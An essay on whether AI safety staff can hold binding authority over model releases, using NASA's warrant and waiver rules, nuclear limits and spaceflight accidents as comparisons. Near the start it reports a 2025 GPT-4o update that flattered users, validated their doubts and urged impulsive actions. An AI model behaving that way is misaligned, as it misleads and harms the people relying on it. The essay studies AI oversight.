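# Independent technical authority in frontier AI without codified engineering standards

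## The argument that AI safety staff cannot hold binding technical authority

Technical authority is the power to set technical requirements, and to approve or refuse departures from them, on behalf of an organisation. At NASA and in the US Navy's submarine programme, engineers hold this power over projects they do not manage, and they can hold up a launch or a sea trial on safety grounds. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also employ people to judge whether a model is safe to release, but it is much less clear that anyone there has to do what those people say. One explanation is that AI safety staff lack the kind of established engineering standards that NASA and Navy engineers can point to.

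OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who spend time with each model before launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). It chose to launch, and the new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began to undo the update three days after completing the rollout, and now says that launching it was the wrong call.

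Those testers were model designers, and OpenAI's account attributes the final decision only to "we". A safety reviewer might instead tell a product manager that the model is behaving strangely and should wait, and the manager might reply that every metric is good and the users are happy. What would make the reviewer's judgment final?

### What it takes for a decision to bind

A decision is binding if the project must follow it unless a named higher authority overturns it. An opinion is advisory if the project may ignore it, even when the opinion is correct, as that of OpenAI's testers was. A binding decision can still be appealed. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA delegated technical authority to named experts, called warrant holders. Either the warrant holder or the programme could take a safety dispute to headquarters, but the programme manager could not settle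 it alone.

A reviewer is independent if the project under review does not fund, supervise or reward her. In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for a strict form of this independence, with an engineering authority that was funded directly by NASA headquarters and had "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

A codified standard is a written, generally accepted rule about what a design must achieve and how its builders show that it complies. For example, NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* sets minimum safety factors, the numbers by which engineers multiply the expected load before checking whether a part is strong enough. NASA allows lower factors only if an adequate engineering risk assessment justifies them.

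The safety margin is the measured distance between what a system can withstand and what its designers expect it to face, once they have applied the required factor. In structural engineering this is a short formula:

margin = (load at which the part fails) ÷ (safety factor × greatest expected load) − 1

A bracket that will carry at most 100 kilonewtons must hold 150 if the safety factor is 1.5, a common figure for crewed spacecraft. If it breaks at 180 in testing, the margin is 180 ÷ 150 − 1, or 20 per cent. If it breaks at 140, the margin is about minus 7 per cent and the design fails, even though 140 is well above the highest load the engineers expect. A manager can dispute the test or the load estimate, but cannot easily dismiss the shortfall as a matter of opinion.

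The manager who wants to fly the weak bracket can ask for a waiver, though, which NASA's *Waiver Process* defines as "a written authorization allowing relief from a requirement". Under NASA's mission assurance rules, whoever is responsible for overseeing the requirement decides whether to grant it. So the manager needs somebody else's signature, which stays on file.

AI companies' nearest equivalent to a codified engineering standard is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them. A framework typically includes capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A model that could help someone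 make a biological weapon would cross one. Frameworks differ from a codified standard because each company writes its own and can rewrite it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has revised its framework as far as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### The argument

What follows is a reconstruction. Some of the authors cited here state parts of it, and none of them states the whole.

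1. NASA's warrant holders, and the overseers of nuclear systems, can bind managers because they apply accepted standards and safety margins.
2. Frontier AI has no equivalent standards or margins.
3. Without them, a safety reviewer's judgement is one disputed opinion among several.
4. The people who are able to judge a frontier model share their expertise with the people who build it.

Therefore AI safety staff can advise a product team but cannot bind it. A product team is the staff who build, improve and ship a model, and whose employer judges them on that work.

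The claim about NASA and nuclear systems is well supported as a description. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, describes how the Navy certifies its nuclear submarines against flooding (separate programmes cover the reactors). Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records and test forms. If the records are missing, the Navy will not certify the boat, however skilled the workers or good their work. The programme manager, the technical authority and the safety office can each stop the process until someone resolves the issue. On NASA, Graham Warwick of Flightglobal quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

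The claim that engineers hold binding authority because they have codified standards is harder to defend. Sullivan's warrant holders are responsible for establishing the standards in their area. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted its engineering authority to develop the standards, to be the only body that could waive them, and to decide what counts as an anomalous event. An engineer's power to write a standard cannot come from that standard, so someone at the top of the organisation must have given it to her. Standards surely make the power easier to use and harder to resent, but the argument requires them to be its source.

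People in the field themselves say that frontier AI lacks equivalent standards. Anthropic reported in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that the science of model evaluation could not yet give conclusive answers. Stelling and colleagues call risk management standards for AI nascent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are routine in older industries.

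One objection is that the standards already exist and AI developers are getting round them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critique of how the AI arms race has shifted risk thresholds, claims that many AI systems would already count as unsafe under long-established principles of safety engineering. If so, a reviewer has something to apply, and applying it honestly would stop many products. The objection is fair for AI used in critical infrastructure, where engineers have their own rules, but it is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. Under a principle such as "show that the system is safe before you rely on it", a reviewer knows who has to prove what, but she still has no figure like the bracket's 150.

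Anthropic's account of biological risk gives the clearest example of a disputed opinion. Its models pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were also ambiguous. Two competent people could read this evidence correctly and still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

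If anything, the reviewer's position is harder than this argument implies. In the GPT-4o case, she would have had only a feeling to set against measurements. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than its testers' judgment. OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing, since its launch process had no test for sycophancy at the time. But in a meeting, even a measurement of the wrong thing looks more like evidence than a colleague's unease does.

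The claim about shared expertise has the least published support, and in its general form it is part of the reconstruction. The GPT-4o testers are an example of the problem it describes. OpenAI says they were experienced model designers who had absorbed the company's specification of how its models should behave. If only such people can judge a model, a manager who dislikes one expert's verdict can ask an equally qualified colleague for another. But NASA's structural engineers also learned the same methods as the engineers whose work they check, and the definition of independence concerns who a reviewer reports to, not how the reviewer was trained. Shared expertise weakens a reviewer's authority mainly when there is no standard for checking the two experts' answers.

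### Impossible, premature, or in need of another basis

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if one also assumes that nothing but standards can make a technical judgement binding. How much the argument proves depends on how one treats that assumption, and people who accept the conclusion could mean three quite different things by that conclusion.

They could mean that binding authority over frontier AI is impossible. That would follow only if the standards will always be missing, and nothing in the evidence above shows that measurement of AI risk cannot get better. Someone might argue that an engineer chooses how thick to make a bracket, whereas a developer trains a model and then finds out what it can do, so any rule will be about the last generation of models. Stelling and colleagues do treat preparing for capabilities that have not yet emerged as a distinctive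 problem of AI, but they also recommend improvements.

People who make this argument could instead mean that binding authority is premature, and that safety staff should advise for now and take on more power as the science matures. This sounds reasonable and fits what Anthropic wrote about the state of evaluation, but "for now" might last a long time. Anthropic adds that its studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If measurement keeps lagging behind new models, safety staff will in practice never get binding authority, and no one will have to defend the claim that they can't hold it.

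The last possibility is that AI safety staff cannot have a warrant holder's kind of authority but could have binding authority on another basis. One candidate is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have known the method since the nuclear industry adopted it in 1965, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that it grew out of regulation that sets goals instead of prescribing hard rules. A reviewer could then refuse a release because of a gap in the developer's argument, without having to cite a number. Feakins and colleagues think that such methods carry over to frontier AI, though they are critical of the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far. However, their subject is how to build the argument, and a reviewer's judgement of it would still be only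 advice unless someone gave the reviewer the power to refuse a release.

### The case for independence where rules are missing

Opponents can accept nearly all of the argument's claims about AI and still conclude that the absence of standards makes an independent judge more necessary. A manager who wants to depart from a standard must openly request a waiver, but without a standard, whoever makes the decision also decides what counts as safe. If the product team decides, it sets its own safety margins, which is what Turcotte objected to at NASA. In AI, there is the further problem that nobody can see when a margin has shrunk.

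The history of the submarine programme gives this some support. According to Sullivan, the Navy issued its certification criterion in December 1963, eight months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. It changed the criterion 37 times over the next eleven years and codified the result in a manual only in 1974. The Navy therefore required certification while the rules were still changing. But it started with a written criterion and a great deal of knowledge about steel and pipework, so the comparison with AI is loose.

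AI companies have also acted on unsettled judgements. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when the A/B tests look good. Both cases suggest that a company can act on a judgement it cannot prove, but they are weaker evidence that safety staff can hold binding authority. Anthropic describes a company decision, with no sign that a reviewer imposed it on unwilling managers, and OpenAI's pledge does not specify who can block a launch.

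*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out a plan for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The plan includes a board of technical experts with binding authority, emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders could trigger, and checkpoints where the project would have to produce a safety case before continuing. Stelling and colleagues offer a reason to think that such arrangements need not wait for the science to mature. Rules about who decides can borrow from other industries, even though methods for analysing the risk may still be under development.

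A defender of the original argument can reasonably reply that an independent reviewer with no standard is unaccountable. She would sometimes stop a harmless product on a hunch, and nobody could show that she was wrong. The opposing case therefore needs a rule for the burden of proof, which decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In April 2025 the testers had to justify a delay, and all they could show was that the model felt off. If the burden had fallen on the people who wanted to launch, they would have had to explain why the model felt off.

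## How standards and safety margins give an engineer binding power

NASA's rules after the Columbia accident are the best evidence that engineers can bind managers because they have standards to apply. Under these rules, a project must obey an engineer on most matters that written requirements cover, and on most others it may proceed over her objection after hearing it.

### The warrant system

The Columbia board's recommendation R7.5-1 called for one engineering authority to control both the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers to them. This matters because a requirement does little to constrain a manager who can waive it. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, a guide for agency staff, the board also wanted this authority to identify, analyse and control hazards throughout the shuttle's life.

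NASA turned this into policy in July 2005. The Administrator, who runs the agency, delegated technical authority to the Chief Engineer, who delegated it further by issuing warrants. The warrants went to individuals with a record of expertise and were not attached to posts. System warrant holders were responsible for hardware and operations. The shuttle had three, for the orbiter, propulsion and ground operations, and the International Space Station had one. Discipline warrant holders each covered one field of engineering across the agency. Both kinds relied on "trusted agents" at NASA's centres to gather and analyse data.

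While doing this work, warrant holders charged their time to a headquarters fund and did not report to any programme or project manager. Before the accident, NASA's safety offices got their money from the programmes they checked. People tend to agree with whoever pays them, and a programme could also limit how closely anyone examined it by limiting what it paid for.

Within her warrant, the holder set the technical requirements, checked that designs met them and decided whether to allow departures. Her authority equalled the programme manager's only on questions of human safety. The manager still ran the programme and balanced its costs against its schedule. Equal authority could not settle a disagreement between them, so in practice the warrant let its holder keep a safety question open until headquarters answered it.

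### Griffin's three certifications

The warrant system lasted about a year in that form. In 2006 Michael Griffin, then a fairly new Administrator, began moving technical authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. There would be no more warrant holders. Each project would have a chief engineer who answered to the engineering management of a NASA centre, and the organisation that knew the discipline would be responsible for a requirement, instead of one person. NASA planned to keep a group of eminent specialists, called Technical Fellows, and pay them as well as its executives, but give them no technical authority.

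Griffin explained his reasoning to NASA's executives in an email that April. A programme manager, he wrote, does not get to set the budget, the deadline or the requirements for safe operation. Other people set those, and the manager has discretion inside them. Before a flight, three parties certify three different things:

- The technical authority certifies that the requirements, if the project meets them, will support safe operation.
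- The programme manager certifies that the project has met them.
- The safety and mission assurance office certifies that the manager has complied.

For a fuel tank, engineering vouches for the required strength, the programme manager vouches for the tank, and the safety office vouches for the manager's claim. The technical authority and the programme manager report to the Administrator through separate chains of command, so neither can order the other to sign.

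A few weeks later Griffin had to write again, because some people on the engineering side had concluded that they owned all the requirements. He told them that the programmes decided what a mission was supposed to accomplish. Engineers could argue about it and managers ought to listen, but the managers made the final decision unless the Administrator's office overruled them, which he thought should be "a big deal".

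The change brought technical authority closer to the projects, so NASA had to add rules to protect its independence. By 2007 a project's chief engineer sat on the project's own boards, though the project did not pay her and centre engineering management signed her performance appraisal. On some projects she could also serve as the systems engineering manager, which is a project job, and the project manager had to agree to her appointment. This was in tension with NASA's principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". NASA therefore barred anyone with both jobs from waiving agency or centre requirements. To change a requirement that had originated at her own level, she needed the agreement of another technical authority who had no project job.

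### Where an engineer's decision stops binding

Under the 2007 rules, a project had to follow a technical authority's direction only on requirements that a technical authority had established. A manager who asked for relief from one of these requirements and disliked the answer could accept it, appeal to the next level up, or withdraw the request and meet the requirement.

Most requirements on a space project are what NASA calls derived requirements, which the project writes for itself as it works out the design. The chief engineer gave her opinion on these like any other senior member of the board, and NASA told projects that they "can and should treat this input accordingly". If she thought a decision was bad enough, she could file a dissenting opinion. The dispute then went up the management and engineering lines together, one level at a time, as far as the Administrator if necessary.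 Meanwhile, the manager could "proceed at risk" as long as the next level up in both lines knew.

So the same engineer, with the same training and separate funding, could bind a manager on a safety factor but only advise him on the choice of tank. Her authority depended on whether someone outside the project had written a requirement. This supports the premise about as clearly as an organisation chart can.

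An engineer's binding power comes from delegation rather than from the standards themselves, though at NASA the written requirements mark how far that power extends. NASA reserved technical authority for people with a formal delegation traceable to the Administrator. An engineer whose salary the project pays may know the safety factor just as well as someone with that delegation, and may have done the calculation himself, but he cannot bind anyone. NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007), a set of training slides, credits engineers like him with "the influence that comes from their expertise" but denies them Technical Authority "(Capital T and Capital A)".

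The one exception was that NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, or a delegate, could suspend any operation in "an extreme case that presents an unacceptable risk" to people, property or the mission. No number defined "unacceptable", so this binding authority rested on judgement. It belonged to a very senior official and was meant for emergencies, which makes it a poor model for everyday review. But NASA evidently accepted that binding power could exist without a codified standard, and it stressed in its slides that the technical authority process left the power to suspend operations intact.

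Standards also make up only part of what NASA's outside advisers think technical authority requires. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, published its report for 2025 in February 2026, and NASA announced that the panel saw technical authority as one source of the agency's biggest challenges. The panel based technical authority on four principles, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026):

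- assured independence from pressure over cost and schedule
- consistent application of standards across programmes
- adequate resources
- sustained commitment from leaders

Only one of the four is about standards, and it is about applying them evenly. An engineer will have trouble holding one project to a safety factor if another project got a waiver just by asking.

SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports the panel's warnings that staff left in 2025 "at a rate not seen in years" and that NASA expected to have about 15,000 people by the end of 2026, the fewest since 1960. The panel also thought that NASA had lost technical oversight by buying unproven crewed spacecraft under contracts meant for services. The contract for Boeing's Starliner capsule discouraged NASA from asserting its responsibility for the crew's safety. An engineer in that position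 may have an excellent standard and still lack the staff or access to check whether a supplier has met it.

### A part that falls 5 per cent short

The margin calculation helps show what an engineer gains from a requirement. Engineers usually base the calculation on the allowable load, which is the load they are prepared to rely on a part to carry, rather than the load at which one part failed in a test. The allowable load is lower than the average load at which samples break, because samples vary.

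Suppose a spacecraft fitting will bear a load of at most 100 kilonewtons and the agency requires a safety factor of 1.4. The fitting must withstand 140 kilonewtons. A fitting that can withstand 154 has a margin of 154 ÷ 140 − 1, or +0.10, and passes, while one that can withstand only 133 has a margin of 133 ÷ 140 − 1, or −0.05, and fails.

The project manager will point out that the weaker fitting can carry a third more than the expected load. He is right, and it will probably survive the flight, but he still has to change something or ask for a waiver. He could thicken the fitting until it can carry 140 kilonewtons, or restrict the flight to keep the load at or below 95 kilonewtons. Either change would bring the margin up to zero.

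Who can approve a waiver depends on whose requirement is being waived. NASA explains this with a pressure vessel. The agency requires a safety factor of N, and a project that is worried about new technology chooses N + m. The project can later drop the extra m and need only notify the next level up, but going down to N − x requires the technical authority's approval. If our project had chosen a factor of 1.5 where the agency required 1.4, a fitting good for 145 kilonewtons under a 100-kilonewton load would miss the project's target, with a margin of −0.03, but meet the agency's, with a margin of +0.04. The project could accept that fitting on its own. A fitting good for 133 kilonewtons has an actual factor of 1.33, which is below the agency's minimum, so no board inside the project can approve it.

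NASA's *Waiver FAQ's* requires the manager to identify the requirement, its source and, if known, the reason for it. He must explain why the fitting cannot or should not meet it, give the technical case for 1.33, assess the remaining risk and propose a way to reduce it. He must also name the level of management that will accept that risk. NASA had a quicker route for requirements that plainly did not apply to a project, but its guidance ruled out reasons such as "it's too hard, expensive, or time consuming" and "I missed it".

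The request goes to the project's chief engineer, but the decision belongs to whoever set the requirement, unless they have formally delegated it. For an agency-wide safety factor, that may be headquarters. In one of NASA's examples, the agency's Chief Engineer keeps the decision on a particular factor for himself. The project's chief engineer finds the right person, collects the views of any other technical authority involved in the decision, and makes sure they have settled their differences before she replies. The manager gets one answer and cannot go from expert to expert seeking a better one. The next level up also learns of the request, in case someone there has relied on the factor of 1.4 in a risk analysis of the whole vehicle.

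If the answer is no, the manager can accept it, appeal or withdraw the request. Flying the fitting anyway is not on the list.

If the technical authority approves the waiver, the project manager still needs another signature. NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), a later standard for the safety office's own requirements, distinguishes approval from acceptance. The technical authority approves a waiver by deciding that the request is within NASA policy, and a manager accepts it by taking responsibility for whatever the added risk leads to. The 2007 guidance on waivers already made this distinction, and the manager who accepted the risk was supposed to rank at least as high as the engineer who approved the waiver. For a waiver decided at headquarters, that meant the head of a mission directorate or someone more senior. Our project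 manager therefore has to convince a headquarters engineer that 1.33 is sound and then get a senior executive to accept the risk, so he may find it easier to thicken the fitting.

### A temperature limit in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators use limits of the same sort, and one of the best known is on the temperature of fuel cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the uranium fuel in most American power reactors. If a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water, the tubes heat up, react with steam and become brittle, and they may shatter when the emergency cooling water reaches them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.46 limits the calculated peak cladding temperature in such an accident to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,204 degrees Celsius).

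A company applying for a reactor licence uses a computer model to calculate how hot the fuel tubes would get after pipe breaks of different sizes in different places, and the Commission's reviewer checks the calculation. Suppose the company reports a peak of 2,080 degrees, but the reviewer finds that the model assumes cooling water returns too quickly, which makes the result 150 degrees too low. The corrected peak is 2,230 degrees, above the 2,200-degree limit, so the design does not comply. The reviewer does not need to show that the core would melt or that even one tube would crack. The company must change the design, change how it will run the plant, or ask the Commission for an exemption.

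The rule also covers errors found after the plant is licensed. An operator normally reports changes and errors in the model once a year. If they shift the calculated peak by more than 50 degrees, the operator has 30 days to report them and propose a schedule for redoing the analysis or otherwise showing that the plant complies. A reviewer therefore learns of a large error even if the plant is still well under the limit.

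The model still requires a lot of judgement. Two specialists can disagree about how fast heat leaves a tube surrounded by steam, and neither may be able to prove the other wrong. But their dispute is over one input to a calculation, and both know which result would rule out the design. In the spacecraft example, a laboratory can pull the fitting apart and read the result from a gauge. The cladding limit shows that a reviewer can use a number with authority even when nobody can directly measure what it describes, so long as both sides accept the method of calculating it.

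### What a standard does for the person who holds it

The most important thing a standard does for the engineer is put the burden of proof on the manager. He has to show that the weak fitting is safe enough, and if his evidence is inconclusive, the requirement stands. She does not have to show that the fitting will break, which she probably could not do. The managers of Columbia's last flight reversed this burden and left worried engineers to prove that foam had damaged the wing. Whoever carries the burden will often lose, because evidence about rare failures is usually thin.

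A standard also makes departures visible, because each one needs a written request, an answer and a notice to people outside the project. Without a standard, a project might accept a safety factor of 1.4 on one flight, 1.33 on the next and 1.25 on the one after, with sensible people agreeing to every step and nobody noticing the total reduction. NASA saw a further advantage in sending requests back to whoever wrote the requirement, who could learn from them whether it needed another look. If ten projects ask for relief from the same requirement, for example, the requirement may well be at fault.

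A junior engineer can use a standard to refuse a senior manager. He may have twice her experience and would probably win a general argument about whether the spacecraft is safe, but with a requirement in place, she only has to show that a fitting does not meet it. NASA also insisted that her direction was to express the view of the engineering community and "not to be the Technical Authority's personal view". A manager who wants to overturn it has to argue against her whole department, which also writes her appraisal. OpenAI's testers had no such backing for their doubts about GPT-4o.

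A third party can also review the refusal. On appeal, a senior official can check whether the load estimate is right, whether the laboratory tested the fitting properly, whether the factor of 1.4 applies to this kind of part and whether the division is correct. An engineer who refused out of excessive caution, or because she dislikes the manager, would soon be found out. This largely answers the complaint that an independent reviewer is unaccountable. The requirement also restrains her, because she cannot use it to refuse the fitting that can bear 154 kilonewtons, however uneasy she feels about it. She would have to argue against that fitting as an adviser, like everyone else.

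### Whether the standard has to be correct

None of these effects depends on 1.4 being the right number. NASA's illustration leaves the safety factor as the letter N, and the procedure works the same way whatever N is. If the agency had settled on 1.3, the same 133-kilonewton fitting, though no stronger, would pass with a margin of +0.02, and the manager would never have written to anybody.

A positive margin also does not mean that a part is safe. Suppose an unforeseen vibration during launch raises the load on the fitting to 160 kilonewtons. The fitting that can carry 154 may well break, even though it has a recorded margin of +0.10 and every required signature. The engineer who approved it had real authority and applied the standard properly, but she relied on a load estimate that was too low.

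The same has happened with nuclear fuel. Besides setting a temperature limit, 10 CFR 50.46 caps cladding oxidation in an accident at 17 per cent of the cladding's original thickness. In 2008 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's researchers concluded that cladding absorbs hydrogen over a long time in a reactor and can become brittle before it reaches that limit. The limit stayed in force for years afterwards. A company would still have failed its review for exceeding it, even though meeting it did not ensure that the cladding would stay sound.

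A standard's correctness matters over the long run. If engineers came to regard a limit as absurd, they would grant waivers to anyone who asked, and the burden of proof would shift back to whoever wanted to say no. A standard has to be credible enough that the people who apply it are willing to defend it, but it doesn't have to be proven correct. A reviewer can refuse a part today based on a number that researchers will revise in ten years.

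Congress gave NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel the duty of advising on "the adequacy of proposed or existing safety standards", as NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* records, but the panel can only advise. In Griffin's scheme, the technical authority had to certify before each flight that the requirements would support safe operation, and the flight could not go ahead without her certificate. She had to use her judgement, because checking the spacecraft against the requirements would not show whether the requirements themselves were adequate.

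## NASA decisions that its standards could not settle

NASA had written requirements for the space shuttle, Boeing's Starliner capsule and the Orion capsule that flew around the Moon in 2026. Nobody could settle four serious disputes over these spacecraft by consulting those requirements. Managers had stopped enforcing one requirement, and the others did not cover the points in dispute.

### Challenger's missing temperature limit

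The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather because the temperature was forecast to fall well below freezing overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster's segments, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to hold back the hot gas. The coldest earlier launch was at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and more gas had got past a seal on that flight than on any other, so they recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

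NASA's launch rules set a minimum air temperature of 31 degrees for the shuttle but no minimum for the seals. One NASA manager complained that the engineers were trying to write a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 missions under the old ones. The existing rule therefore helped the people who wanted to fly. NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify the danger, but he could not, because he had one bad result from a cold day and gas had also got past a seal on a 75-degree day.

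Thiokol had something close to a veto, because a senior NASA official on the call said he would not launch against the company's recommendation. But Thiokol's managers held that veto, and during a break in the call they overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard. Boisjoly later testified that it had been up to the engineers to prove the launch unsafe.

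NASA officials had also claimed a safety margin that the seals did not have. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned about a third of the way into a seal, and they described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

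In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, makes a similar complaint about a computer model of the joint. He opposed the Artemis II flight, so he has an interest in finding parallels. He writes that the model's users called its results conservative, even though it rested on a narrow set of tests and left out how the joint flexed under load and opened a gap. He goes too far in denying that temperature caused the accident, since the official investigation blamed a faulty joint that was too sensitive to several conditions, including cold. But he is right that engineers cannot use a model to establish a margin against a kind of failure it leaves out.

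### Columbia and the foam that became normal

Before the Columbia accident, NASA had a requirement that covered the problem. The shuttle's specifications did not allow the external fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle. The tank shed foam insulation anyway, and the Columbia board later counted foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. As shuttles kept returning safely and workers kept repairing the tiles, NASA came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

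In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of a space shuttle's boosters. Managers decided not to class the strike as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required them to resolve it before the next launch, and flew two more missions. On the second, in January 2003, foam struck the leading edge of Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry 16 days later, killing its seven astronauts.

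During the flight, engineers asked for military images of the wing. The mission's managers refused, partly because nobody could show that the images were necessary, though the engineers needed the images to show this. The damage analysis relied instead on a tool called Crater, which had been tested with far smaller pieces of foam. Camarda says that Johnson Space Center, which ran the analysis, sent no email asking the impact specialists at NASA's other centres for help.

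The debris requirement was ineffective because the people it was supposed to restrain could also decide that a breach didn't count. The independent engineering authority that the Columbia board called for would have taken that decision away from them, but it could not have made the foam predictable. Camarda flew on the next shuttle mission, in July 2005, the same month NASA set up its warrant system. Before launch, he writes, analysts estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that one foam ramp would kill the crew. The ramp came off during the ascent and nearly hit the wing.

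### Starliner comes home empty

In June 2024, several of Starliner's thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station on its first crewed flight, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its movement. NASA and Boeing spent the summer firing the thrusters in orbit and testing others on the ground, without finding the root cause. NASA's leaders then decided not to bring the two astronauts home in Starliner, although Boeing had said publicly that it was confident in the capsule. Starliner landed empty that September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

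In 2024, NASA could refuse because it was unable to show that the thrusters would work, and nobody had to prove that they would fail again. Boisjoly's evidence in 1986 was about as good, but the default then was to fly. NASA also had a second capsule available this time, which must have made refusing easier.

The investigators whose report NASA released in February 2026 were much more critical of the rest of the programme. They found hardware failures, gaps in testing, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns, which together created risks inconsistent with NASA's safety standards for human spaceflight. The agency wanted two companies that could carry its astronauts and let that aim influence engineering decisions, "especially during and immediately after the mission". Jared Isaacman, who had become Administrator in December 2025, said that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds",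 according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

Before the crewed launch, Starliner's managers had been much more willing to accept uncertainty. Three thrusters had failed on an uncrewed flight in 2022. According to Aerospace America, Isaacman told reporters that investigators of these earlier problems often stopped before finding the direct cause and either applied a fix or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". The root cause of the 2024 failures was still unknown when the investigation's findings came out.

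Isaacman's Starliner briefing also gave the best example here of a clear rule that NASA was slow to apply. Direct costs of $2 million are enough to make a mishap Type A, NASA's most serious class. Isaacman said Starliner's costs had passed that threshold a hundred times over. There was no scientific dispute about whether they qualified, but NASA did not declare a Type A mishap until February 2026, 20 months after the thrusters failed. Isaacman listed the delay among the agency's mistakes.

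### The Artemis II heat shield

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Its heat shield design had flown only once before, on the uncrewed Artemis I. The shield consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that protects the capsule from the heat of re-entry by charring and slowly wearing away. When Artemis I returned in December 2022, engineers found that charred material had broken off its shield in chunks in about 100 places. The cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA concluded that a crew would have survived.

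The design called for the char to wear away evenly, so engineers could recognise the damage as an anomaly at once. But they had no equally clear way to decide how to respond. In the public argument that followed, neither NASA nor its critics cited a written limit on how many chunks a heat shield could lose and still fly with a crew.

Howard Hu, who managed the Orion programme, told reporters in March 2023 that the shield had "a significant amount of margin leftover". Camarda replies that nobody can claim a margin without understanding how the part fails, which was also Feynman's objection to the eroded seals. NASA's leaders later came closer to this view. In AmericaSpace's *Artemis II Orion Heatshield Update* (2024), the Artemis official Amit Kshatriya says that the agency no longer assumes a critical part is within margin when the part behaves unexpectedly.

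At first the burden of proof was on the programme. NASA's leaders told the investigators to "not worry about building flight rationale" and to understand the physics, according to *Paul Hill Leading IRB on Orion's Heat Shield*. "Flight rationale" is NASA's term for the argument that flying with a known problem is acceptable, which is close to a safety case.

Investigators eventually traced the cracking to gas trapped in the Avcoat during Orion's "skip" re-entry, in which the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then made its final descent. Between the dips, the heating eased and char formed more slowly, but the hot Avcoat kept producing gas. Most of the blocks were not permeable enough to let the gas escape, so pressure built up until the material cracked. Ground tests before the flight had not revealed the problem because they used more intense heat, which produced a porous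 char that released the gas.

NASA based this explanation on 121 tests and about 200 samples from the returned shield. The best clue was that the few permeable patches had not cracked. According to SpaceNews, the agency's inspector general noted in the spring of 2024 that the tests could produce char loss but not the exact conditions of the flight. NASA then upgraded its test facility to reproduce the flight more closely. None of the experts Wattles interviewed for CNN's *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* disputed the cause.

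They disputed how to address the heat shield problem. According to the inspector general's audit, *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (NASA OIG, 2024), engineers had been considering whether to modify the shield or change Orion's path through the atmosphere. Workers had attached the Artemis II shield before Artemis I flew, and replacing it might have taken a year or more. In December 2024 NASA (2024) announced that it would keep the shield and change the path.

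The new path limited Orion to 1,775 nautical miles between entering the atmosphere and the end of the heating. This made the skip much smaller and left less time for gas to build up. But it also removed about half of each launch window, as Kshatriya explained in The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024).

The new shield was worse in permeability, the property that mattered most. About 6 per cent of the Artemis I shield had been permeable, but none of the Artemis II shield was. *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna, 2026) explains that NASA made the change before it understood the problem, because less permeable blocks made it easier to test how well they were bonded to the capsule. Future shields would use permeable blocks, but for Artemis II NASA had to rely on the re-entry path alone.

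### What the crack model left out

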